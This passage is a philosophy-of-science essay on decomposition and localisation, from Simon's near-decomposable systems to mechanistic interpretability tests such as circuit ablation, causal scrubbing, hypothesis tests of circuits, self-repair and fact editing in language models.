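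### Simon's near-decomposability

A system can be worth decomposing even if its parts are not fully separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly between them. His example was a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures differ at first, they soon become nearly equal within each room but take much longer to even out between rooms.

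Take four cubicles with temperatures x₁ to x₄. Cubicles 1 and 2 share a room, and cubicles 3 and 4 share the room next door. The temperatures change according to

dx/dt = (B + εC)x,

where

```
      −1   1   0   0             −2   0   1   1
B =    1  −1   0   0       C =    0  −2   1   1
       0   0  −1   1              1   1  −2   0
       0   0   1  −1              1   1   0  −2
```

B describes heat exchange within the rooms. It is block-diagonal, meaning that its non-zero entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, here one for each room. C describes heat exchange between the rooms, and the small number ε sets its strength. The positive entries are the rates at which one cubicle warms another, and the negative ones account for the heat that each cubicle gives up. In an example where time is in minutes and ε is 0.01, a cubicle exchanges heat with the other cubicle in its room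 a hundred times faster than with either cubicle in the next room.

| Time | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.0° | 20.0° | 18.0° | 14.0° |
| 2 minutes | 23.8° | 23.6° | 16.3° | 16.3° |
| 60 minutes | 20.4° | 20.4° | 19.6° | 19.6° |

The temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks in proportion to e^(−2.02t), while the difference between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.04t), about fifty times more slowly. If a researcher ignores ε and studies the first room alone, her predictions are wrong by only 0.3 degrees after two minutes. After an hour, she still predicts 24 degrees and is wrong by 3.6.

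Simon concluded that each subsystem in a system like this behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. For example, to predict the first room's temperature in an hour, the researcher needs the average temperature next door, but not the temperature of each cubicle there.

Both conclusions depend on ε being small. If it were 0.5, differences within a room would shrink at a rate of 3 and differences between rooms at a rate of 2, so she could treat a room as a unit for hardly any time. The conclusions also depend on grouping the cubicles correctly. If she paired cubicle 1 with 3 and cubicle 2 with 4, she would find strong interactions between her supposed subsystems and might wrongly conclude that the building could not be decomposed.

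### What changes in a feedforward network

Simon's definition is about systems that evolve over time. In a feedforward network, information passes through the layers once, without settling into an equilibrium. A language model feeds each token it produces back in as input, but each pass through its layers still runs in one direction. These networks therefore have no short run in which the parts are nearly independent or long run in which only averages matter.

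Researchers can still ask whether the weights between two layers are nearly block-diagonal, but they learn less from the answer than they would for the building. For example, a network might have four units in each layer, again in two pairs, with each unit adding up the outputs of its own pair in the previous layer with a weight of 1 and those of the other pair with a weight of 0.01. If all the inputs are positive, ReLU changes nothing. After one layer, an input to the other pair has 1% as much influence on a unit as an equal input to the unit's own pair. After ten layers it has about 10% as much, and after 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, about 74%. Weak coupling at every layer can thus add up to strong coupling across the network. Real weights are both positive and negative, so the influences may cancel out or grow much faster.

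A small weight does not always have a small effect, either. A later weight of 100 restores a signal that an earlier weight of 0.01 has reduced, and a tiny input can push a neuron's sum from just below zero to just above it. In the building, mixing within a room erases details before they can affect the next room, but a network can preserve a detail through many layers and use it at the end. In transformers, attention heads determine from the input how much information to move between positions, so the strength of these interactions changes from one prompt to the next.

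Near-decomposability may also be the wrong requirement. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, argues that biochemists who study parts in isolation instead need the causal laws that govern a part to be the same in isolation as in the whole pathway. He thinks pathways might often fail this requirement, so biochemists may often have no justification for the strategy. A trained network's neurons meet the requirement trivially, because each one computes the same function of its inputs wherever those inputs come from. But researchers are usually interested in claims about larger parts and what they do for a task. For example, the claim "head A carries the name of the day" may be true on some prompts and false on others, even though head A's weights never change.

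### Silberstein and Chemero's objection

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, challenge philosophers who hold that biology has no viable alternative to mechanistic explanation. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation.
2. Systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both.
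3. So defenders of mechanistic explanation must either stretch it to cover explanations in which the strategies fail, or admit that biology contains counterexamples.

Silberstein and Chemero have in mind explanations that use the mathematics of networks and of change over time. In a small-world network, most nodes are a few steps apart, and two neighbours of the same node are often neighbours themselves. This pattern helps explain how fast a disease spreads through a population, and the explanation gives no individual a special role. They think some explanations of cognitive capacities and of disorders such as schizophrenia work similarly, through the overall pattern of connections in the brain.

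Silberstein and Chemero's second premise is stronger for localisation than for decomposition. A network explanation assigns no distinct operation to each node, but researchers must still divide the brain into nodes before measuring the distances between them. In a draft posted in 2012, Silberstein and Chemero claim that network explanations violate both strategies on any non-trivial interpretation. The qualification matters because, if having parts were enough, everything larger than an elementary particle would be decomposable, though a defender can reasonably ask where to draw the line between trivial and non-trivial interpretations.

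The first premise is about what a mechanistic explanation *is*, and Bechtel and Richardson had already allowed for mechanisms whose components have no functions of their own. Treated as heuristics, the strategies do not need to work everywhere, and Silberstein and Chemero's examples would mark their limits in the way that Wimsatt recommends. The objection does more damage to anyone who claims that a complex system can be explained only by its parts and their functions. (Whether one system can have several good explanations of different kinds is a separate question.)

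### Bechtel's reply and double dissociations

Bechtel had answered a similar challenge in 1997 from researchers who wanted to describe the mind with the mathematics of dynamical systems, without components. He thought they were attacking too strong a version of decomposition. Components need only "first-order independence", enough for researchers to say what each one does, and may still modulate one another's activity. For example, researchers had identified 32 areas in the macaque's visual system and about 300 sets of connections between them, roughly a third of those possible, but still thought that different areas processed colour, shape and movement.

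The philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, as a model of how a system can work without separate operations. As the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster, two hinged arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. Bechtel replied that the spindle, arms and valve clearly do different jobs. However, these are not the jobs an engineer planning the task in advance would list, such as measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. A decomposition can therefore fail because researchers guessed the wrong operations, even if the system has parts that do different jobs.

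Critics had a stronger case against the double dissociation, one of the main tools for finding separate parts. In a double dissociation, one patient can do task A but not task B, another can do B but not A, and psychologists infer that the tasks depend on separate processes. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues showed that damage to a single connectionist network can produce the same pattern. Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation alone therefore does not establish totally separate pathways. He also reports the criticism that the search for perfectly pure cases may never end, which could make the programme degenerate.

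But he thinks these networks support decomposition in a weaker form. He argues that they can imitate separate pathways because their parts carry out different tasks, so damage in different places causes different deficits. That conclusion is too strong. In an invented network, unit 1 contributes 6 points to task A and 4 to task B, unit 2 contributes 4 to A and 6 to B, and each task needs at least 5 points. Without unit 1, the network fails at A and succeeds at B. Without unit 2, it does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but both units contribute to both tasks, so it establishes only that they contribute in different proportions. Researchers who ablate attention heads and count the failures can also mistake a difference in proportions for a division of tasks.

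Bechtel's other example comes from Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto (1991), who trained a system of three networks and a fourth that selected which of them should respond. The system learned to use one network to identify letters and another to locate them. Nobody had assigned these tasks in advance, so training can produce specialised parts. However, the designers had already divided the system into separate networks, and training only allocated the tasks among them. A language model begins with no such division between tasks.

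First-order independence is a weaker requirement than isolation, but Bechtel's defence would still fail if nobody could say what a part does without describing the state of the whole system. But he sets no threshold for how much a description may mention the rest of the system before the part stops being independent.

### Burnston's functions in context

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston concedes more to the critics. He calls the view they attack atomism. An atomist specifies what each part does with little reference to the surrounding system and then explains the system by combining these fixed functions. Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism, but denies that they also refute decomposition.

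Burnston's main example is area MT in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists long regarded as an area for motion. Later experiments found that it also represents depth. Its responses to depth predict animals' depth judgements, and stimulating the area can change those judgements. Because 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth, an atomist could not easily divide MT into a part for each. Burnston concludes that the same cells have different functions in different contexts.

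In his view the brain is still decomposable if researchers can specify what each part is doing within a given context, and if different parts change their functions with context in different ways. He also describes how one group of cells might serve several functions. The group might fire at the same rate for light and for dark, but at the peak of a background electrical rhythm for dark and at the trough for light. Other areas that respond to the rhythm's timing could then tell the two signals apart.

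Burnston's version is much harder to refute. The claim that MT represents motion and nothing else is false if MT represents depth even once, but the claim that MT represents motion in contexts of type c is false only if the failure occurs in a context of that type, and a determined defender can redefine c after every failure. Burnston partly guards against this by advising researchers to find out which changes of context alter an area's function and which do not. For instance, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects, so researchers can predict that it will do the same for new objects of either kind. The background rhythm would also help, because experimenters can measure it separately from the function they are trying to predict. Without an independent way to identify the context, saying that an area does something else in that context only redescribes the failure.

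*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a sequel to Silberstein and Chemero's article, argues that concessions like these leave too little of mechanistic explanation. On its account, mechanistic explanation is often false of complex biological systems if it requires decomposition and localisation, and risks becoming trivial or "just a description of scientific methodology" if it does not.

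This is a fair complaint against a theory of explanation that claims to be distinctive. It is less worrying for Bechtel and Richardson, who already call decomposition and localisation "strategies in scientific research" in their subtitle. Neither reply makes decomposition empty, but each gives up some of its predictions. An atomist who knows what a part does in one task can predict what it will do in the next, while on Burnston's view researchers have to check. A heuristic is mainly useful for saving effort, and this one saves less as researchers have to check more contexts separately.

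Much of mechanistic interpretability is contextualist in practice, whatever researchers believe, because a patching result holds only for certain prompts. Researchers become atomists when they name a component after what it did on those prompts and expect it to do the same on all others.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They doubt that isolated explanation methods can reveal how a trained network's parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond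 to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

Researchers also have much better access to a network than Broca had to a brain. They know every weight and can repeat any experiment as often as they like. Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and think existing evidence strongly suggests that modern AI systems are "decomposable enough" for the approach to be valuable. They say researchers can find out how decomposable a particular network is only by making a serious attempt to decompose it, though they accept that better methods keep expanding the range of systems that researchers can usefully decompose.

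Some philosophers would object that a neural network is not a mechanism, because it is a mathematical object that computers simulate, with no physical neurons. Rabiza replies that functional organisation is enough to make it one. He regards explanations of networks as "mechanism sketches", which leave out the hardware but still identify components and what they do. Localisation in a network therefore means finding a place in its computational graph.

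Rabiza, like Kästner and Crook, uses the curve detectors of InceptionV1 as the main case. *Curve Detectors* describes ten of these neurons in one layer, which together respond to curves in all orientations, regardless of brightness, texture or colour.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) combined the two strategies in *Curve Circuits* to find out how the network builds its curve detectors. They sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they respond to, such as lines or contrasts between colours. Then they traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input and examined the weights. In the circuit they describe, simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to explain.

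They followed this structure when they rebuilt the detectors by hand in a blank network. To test the result, they showed the artificial and natural detectors the same synthetic curves. The artificial neurons' responses approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Rebuilding a circuit is a harder test of an explanation than describing it, because gaps in a description are easy to miss. "Lines combine into curves" sounds like an explanation, but it does not specify which lines, in which positions or with what weights. Whoever builds the network by hand has to choose a number for every connection, and researchers can then measure its responses. If the account leaves out something essential, the network will probably not detect curves. Kästner and Crook consider the reconstruction a severe test in Mayo's sense, and are confident in the proposed organisation of the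 circuit because it passed.

How severe the test was depends on the claim. The reconstruction is excellent evidence that this algorithm can detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because different algorithms can produce identical outputs. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) or as 2·ReLU(x) − x. The two agree for every x, so we could not tell from the outputs which one a network uses. We could tell from the intermediate values, because when x is 3, the first adds 3 and 0, while the second subtracts 3 from 6.

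Cammarata and colleagues read their algorithm off InceptionV1's own weights, which makes their case much stronger than matching outputs alone would. Comparing the two networks' responses at every layer, on photographs as well as synthetic curves, would be a more demanding test. How often they adjusted the weights of the network they built after seeing the results also matters, since enough adjustment can make a poor account fit.

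InceptionV1 was also a favourable place to start. Kästner and Crook point out that the design of convolutional networks reflects how images are composed, with simple shapes making up complex ones. Its engineers had therefore built in some hierarchy before anyone looked for it, so success there is only weak evidence about how often the strategies will work on other networks.

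## Testing whether a behaviour is located in a circuit

When researchers say that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, they usually make three claims that can fail separately. The circuit is *sufficient* if the network still shows the behaviour when they ablate everything outside the circuit. It is *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when they ablate only the circuit. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its parts makes a noticeable difference. Without the minimality requirement, the whole network would count as a circuit for everything it does.

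Redundancy can prevent any circuit from meeting all three conditions. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one. Each copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other still works if it is removed. The two copies together are sufficient and necessary but not minimal, because removing a single part disables only one copy. A circuit can therefore fail a test even though the behaviour is localised.

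### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Much of the debate about circuit tests concerns one example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes sentences about two people. In one sentence, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text stops at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". On more than 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits.

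Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking for the attention heads that affected the answer and then for the heads that affected those. The circuit they describe finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. "Duplicate token" heads detect that John has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use that information to steer later heads away from John. "Name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. The circuit also includes some supporting heads and a few that make the correct answer less likely, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes.

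The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. They give its size as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position. They also left all the MLP layers intact. Ablating any one MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with the MLPs.

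To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to choose but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's margin. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, came closer to the full model, so this score alone could not show which circuit was more complete.

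They therefore added a test of completeness. If M is the full model, C the circuit and F the average margin, they removed the same set of heads K from both and calculated

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. It did when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the K that produced the largest gap between the two, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original margin. This refutes the claim that the 26 heads and the MLPs are all that is relevant, but not the weaker claim that they produce most of the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

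The circuit also led to a new prediction that, if the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence for its location, since anyone who suspected that the model detects repeated names could have made the same prediction without knowing which heads do it.

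### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but not whether researchers have described those parts correctly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) set out a stricter test, in which the researcher must state what each important component represents. If the description is right, the network should perform as well as before when a component's activation is replaced with its activation on any other input for which it should represent the same thing.

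Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a circuit by replacing activations with ones from other inputs, wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be interchangeable, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If the hypothesis treats another component as irrelevant, that component's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, all the way back to the input.

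Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial explanations preserved 88% and 84% of its performance, and the combined, more specific explanation preserved 72%. Redwood Research also tested explanations of induction, in which a model that has seen A B predicts B the next time it sees A. The simplest account of the heads that do this preserved only 35% of performance. A revised account, in which the heads compare three tokens instead of one and use information from additional pathways, preserved 86%.

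Some of that improvement was predictable, because an explanation that lets more information through permits fewer replacements, and fewer replacements usually do less damage. The revision is progressive in Lakatos's sense only if the new explanation also predicts something that did not guide the revision, such as performance on a different kind of text.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the score is the same whichever one the explanation says a component represents. If an explanation leaves out components that push the model away from the correct answer, scrubbing them can raise the score and hide other omissions. Redwood Research therefore regards a high score as evidence for an explanation, but accepts that later arguments may overturn that evidence.

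Members of the team drew unusually pessimistic conclusions. One wrote a few months later that he no longer knew what the percentages meant. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris called the negative results the project's core contribution, said they had led the team to abandon interpretability research, and doubted that anyone would produce a very faithful explanation of a realistic model. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had passed similar tests quite well. The low scores refuted particular explanations, but the decision to stop was a judgement about whether the strategy was worth the effort. Other researchers had the same evidence and carried on. Geiger (2025) has since unified causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis in one mathematical framework, in which faithfulness is a matter of degree.

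### Three tests of an ideal circuit

A score of 87% or 72% is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) sought a standard in statistical hypothesis tests. In such a test, a researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as hers if a null hypothesis were true. She rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen threshold (here 5%). Shi and colleagues devised three tests in which the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit.

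*Equivalence.* An ideal circuit should do the task as well as the full network. If s is the score on a task input X, the null hypothesis is

|P(s(C(X)) > s(M(X))) − ½| < 0.1,

which means that the circuit beats the full network on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

The independence test checks whether removing a circuit removes everything the network uses for the task, as removing an ideal circuit should. The null hypothesis is that the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full network's scores. If the remaining network tends to do better on the prompts where the full network does better, it has kept some information relevant to the task.

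An ideal circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no useless edges. For a baseline, Shi and colleagues repeatedly add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its edges. The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random edge does, at least 90% of the time. The circuit fails the test if they reject this hypothesis for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

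They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without training, so researchers know in advance which parts carry out the program. One of these transformers reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The other four came from trained models. Besides indirect objects and induction, they covered a "greater-than" task (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) and a "docstring" task (predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function).

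| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Compiled | Pass, by design | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's | Compiled | Pass, by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two-layer transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass (doubtful) |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

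In the original results table, a tick must mean that the null hypothesis was retained, although the caption says that a tick means it was rejected. In the independence test, the p-values are 1.000 for the compiled circuits and 0.669 for induction, all with ticks, and 0.01 for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, both with crosses. If the caption were right, the compiled circuits would have failed every test and the indirect-object circuit would have passed them all, which the rest of the paper contradicts.

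The one test the docstring circuit passed, minimality, is also questionable. The main text says that the circuit is minimal, but the appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

The equivalence results also need careful interpretation, because the test counts how often a circuit outscores its full network and ignores by how much. The induction circuit outscored its network on 3% of inputs, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the indirect object circuit on 24%, all well below 40%. But a circuit that scored 5.99 whenever the network scored 6.00 would also fail, while one that scored 3 points too high on half the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest would pass. An exact copy would fail too, because it never outscores the original, so Shi and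 colleagues did not run the test on the compiled circuits, whose performance is identical to the full network's by design.

### What a pass is worth

The null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes whenever the data fail to reject that hypothesis, either because the circuit is good or because there are too few data. A circuit that beats the network on 5 out of 20 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.13, but one that does so on 50 out of 200, the same proportion, fails decisively. In Mayo's terms, a pass is good evidence only if a faulty circuit would probably have failed, and Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often faulty circuits pass. The induction circuit's data set had only 40 sequences, which is a reason for caution about its success in the independence test.

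The compiled transformers are useful controls because they show that a true circuit can pass the independence and minimality tests. Researchers could also use them to measure how often a false circuit passes, by deleting an edge from a circuit they know to be correct, or adding a useless edge, and then running the tests.

Shi and colleagues also ran more flexible tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special. A circuit passes only if this hypothesis is rejected, so a pass is positive evidence. To test sufficiency, they asked whether the circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

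The test for necessity compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could also include edges from the proposed circuit, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage.

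Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance from removing a circuit cannot by itself establish the circuit's quality. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, they found that removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts. This did not happen when they set activations to zero.

They could also remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. So the evidence counts strongly against the claim that these are exactly the right edges, but it supports the claim that the behaviours depend much more on these edges than on most others. Both claims are about localisation, and a researcher who reports that "the circuit was validated" or "the circuit failed" should say which claim she means.

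### Self-repair and the backup defence

Wang and colleagues found a further problem when they ablated all three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy it instead. They called these heads "backup name movers" and included eight of them in the circuit.

An invented model with two heads, P and Q, shows how this can mislead researchers. Normally P adds 5 points to the right name's margin, Q adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 1. But if P has not written the name into the residual stream, Q writes it instead and adds 4 points.

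| Heads removed | From P | From Q | From the rest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing head P lowers performance by 1 point, and removing head Q has no effect. A researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters much, but removing both lowers performance by 5 points.

She could find out what is happening by measuring P's effect in two ways. Its *total effect* is the change in the margin when she ablates P and lets later components react, here a loss of 1. Its *direct effect* is the change when she ablates P but holds all later components at their normal values so that Q cannot compensate, here a loss of 5. The 4-point difference is the compensation.

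*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablating whole attention layers, rather than single heads, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. It used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers compensated for the damage. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since damage to one layer can also disrupt later ones. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the loss.

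Some of this compensation came from late MLP layers rather than from backups. These layers normally reduce the score of the model's preferred answer, and when the ablation lowered that score, they reduced it less. In one late layer, this accounted for almost all of the compensation. A researcher who attributes the whole 70% to backup heads would look for some heads that do not exist.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model was trained without dropout. Their result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

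A defender of a localisation claim can blame self-repair when an ablation has little effect. This explanation is sometimes true, but it is ad hoc if the defender says only that *something* must have compensated. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three, so when a critic fails to find the backup in one group, the defender can always suggest another.

The defence becomes testable once it names the backup. If the defender says that Q replaces P, then

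- Q should write more of the answer into the stream when P is missing;
- ablating P should cause a large loss if the researcher holds Q at its normal value;
- ablating P and Q together should do much more damage than ablating P with a randomly chosen head;
- all of this should hold on prompts that played no part in identifying Q.

The last condition matters because researchers usually find backups by looking for the heads that respond most strongly. Wang and colleagues chose their eight this way. In the undamaged model, four of the eight behaved much like the name movers and the other four did not, which gives the choice partial independent support. The discovery of self-repair in a very different model is also evidence that backups are real, although it does not show that these eight belong in the circuit.

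A critic may still think the behaviour is spread over many components and no pair is special. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, recall that early researchers removed units from neural networks at random and found "graceful degradation", a gradual decline in performance as the damage increased. Removing P and Q together should cause a sudden drop in performance if they have a special relationship. If the behaviour is widely distributed, removing many other pairs should do similar damage, and the decline should be gradual. A defender who predicts the sudden drop in advance therefore makes a claim that the test could refute.

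### When the score depends on the ablation

Even without self-repair, a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Researchers have to decide whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what values to substitute, and whether to ablate at every position in the text.

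Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Substituting activations from single prompts instead of averages tended to lower it, as did ablating at every position. When they ablated connections only at the positions the circuit specifies, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model's. This is worrying because that version of the test best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

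The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If a researcher averages the margins first, the circuit scores 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If she calculates a percentage for each prompt first, she gets 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. An average can look good because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

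Miller and colleagues' most instructive case is a transformer compiled to calculate the proportion of x's in its input. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) breaks the program, which implies that it is. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three discovery algorithms that used replacement, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used replacement both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

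Even when researchers know the program, which circuit is correct depends on the ablation they use. That does not make circuit claims arbitrary, because different ablations test different things. Setting attention heads to zero in GPT-2 tests for everything the model needs to name the indirect object, including whatever tells it that a name should come next. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages preserves that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names. If a researcher states her question and chooses a suitable ablation in advance, her circuit can fail the test, but if she chooses the ablation after seeing the scores, she can defend almost any circuit.

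### Circuits that change with the sample

Researchers usually have to find a circuit before they can test it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this search as statistical estimation. An algorithm estimates the importance of each component from a sample of prompts, and a selection rule then determines which components to keep. The circuit therefore depends on the sample, the alterations to the prompts and the settings of the rule, as well as on the model. Researchers seldom report how uncertain their estimates are.

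Suppose an algorithm keeps every edge whose estimated importance is above 0.11. An edge with a true importance of 0.10 should be left out, but if the estimates vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.03, the edge will appear in about 37% of the circuits the algorithm finds. If many edges are this close to the threshold, the algorithm will find a different circuit from each sample, even though the model has not changed.

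*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit researchers find often changes substantially when they replace their examples with others that mean the same thing, or add or remove a few. With EAP-IG, an automatic method for finding circuits, paraphrasing the prompts is enough to change the circuit markedly.

The instability may arise because the estimates are noisy, because the model processes paraphrases differently, or because several circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well. Researchers can separate the first two causes by repeating the search on fresh prompts with the same wording. If the resulting circuits differ from one another as much as those found with paraphrases do, the problem is probably noise. If they agree with each other but differ from those found with paraphrases, the wording matters, and the original claim was too broad.

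Instability counts against the claim that a particular list of edges *is* the circuit. It counts less against a claim about the edges that appear in, say, 95% of repetitions. That claim is also easier to refute, because it predicts what another researcher will find with a new sample.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers who know where a network stores a fact might expect to be able to change it there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the model's representation of the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored its internal activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most effective places included MLP layers in the middle of the network. By editing the weights of one such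 layer, they made the model say that the tower was in Rome. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better in the layers where tracing finds a strong effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing other layers too. For the standard task, replacing one fact with another, they found essentially no relationship between the strength of the tracing effect in a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not singled out. In one variant of the task, tracing results helped predict success, but knowing which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

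In Mayo's terms, the original edit was not a severe test of where the fact was stored, because it would probably have succeeded even if the fact had been stored elsewhere. A change to a late layer can make the model output "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, without altering the part of the model that retrieves "Paris".

Hase and colleagues refuted the assumption that causal tracing identifies the best place to edit. They did not show that facts have no location, and tracing may still correctly identify where restoring an activation brings back an answer.

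Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether knowledge is localised in language models, partly because they mean different things by "localised". Some mean that they can read a fact from a small set of units, others that intervening on such a set changes the model's answer, and others that they can alter the fact by changing a small set of weights. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. Rephrasing the question can also change which units seem to carry a fact. "Knowledge is localised" is therefore too vague to refute until its proponents specify the kind of localisation, the units and the range of questions.

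### Lesions in a microprocessor

Of these cases, only the compiled transformers have a known mechanism against which researchers can check their results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. Then they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked which games still started.

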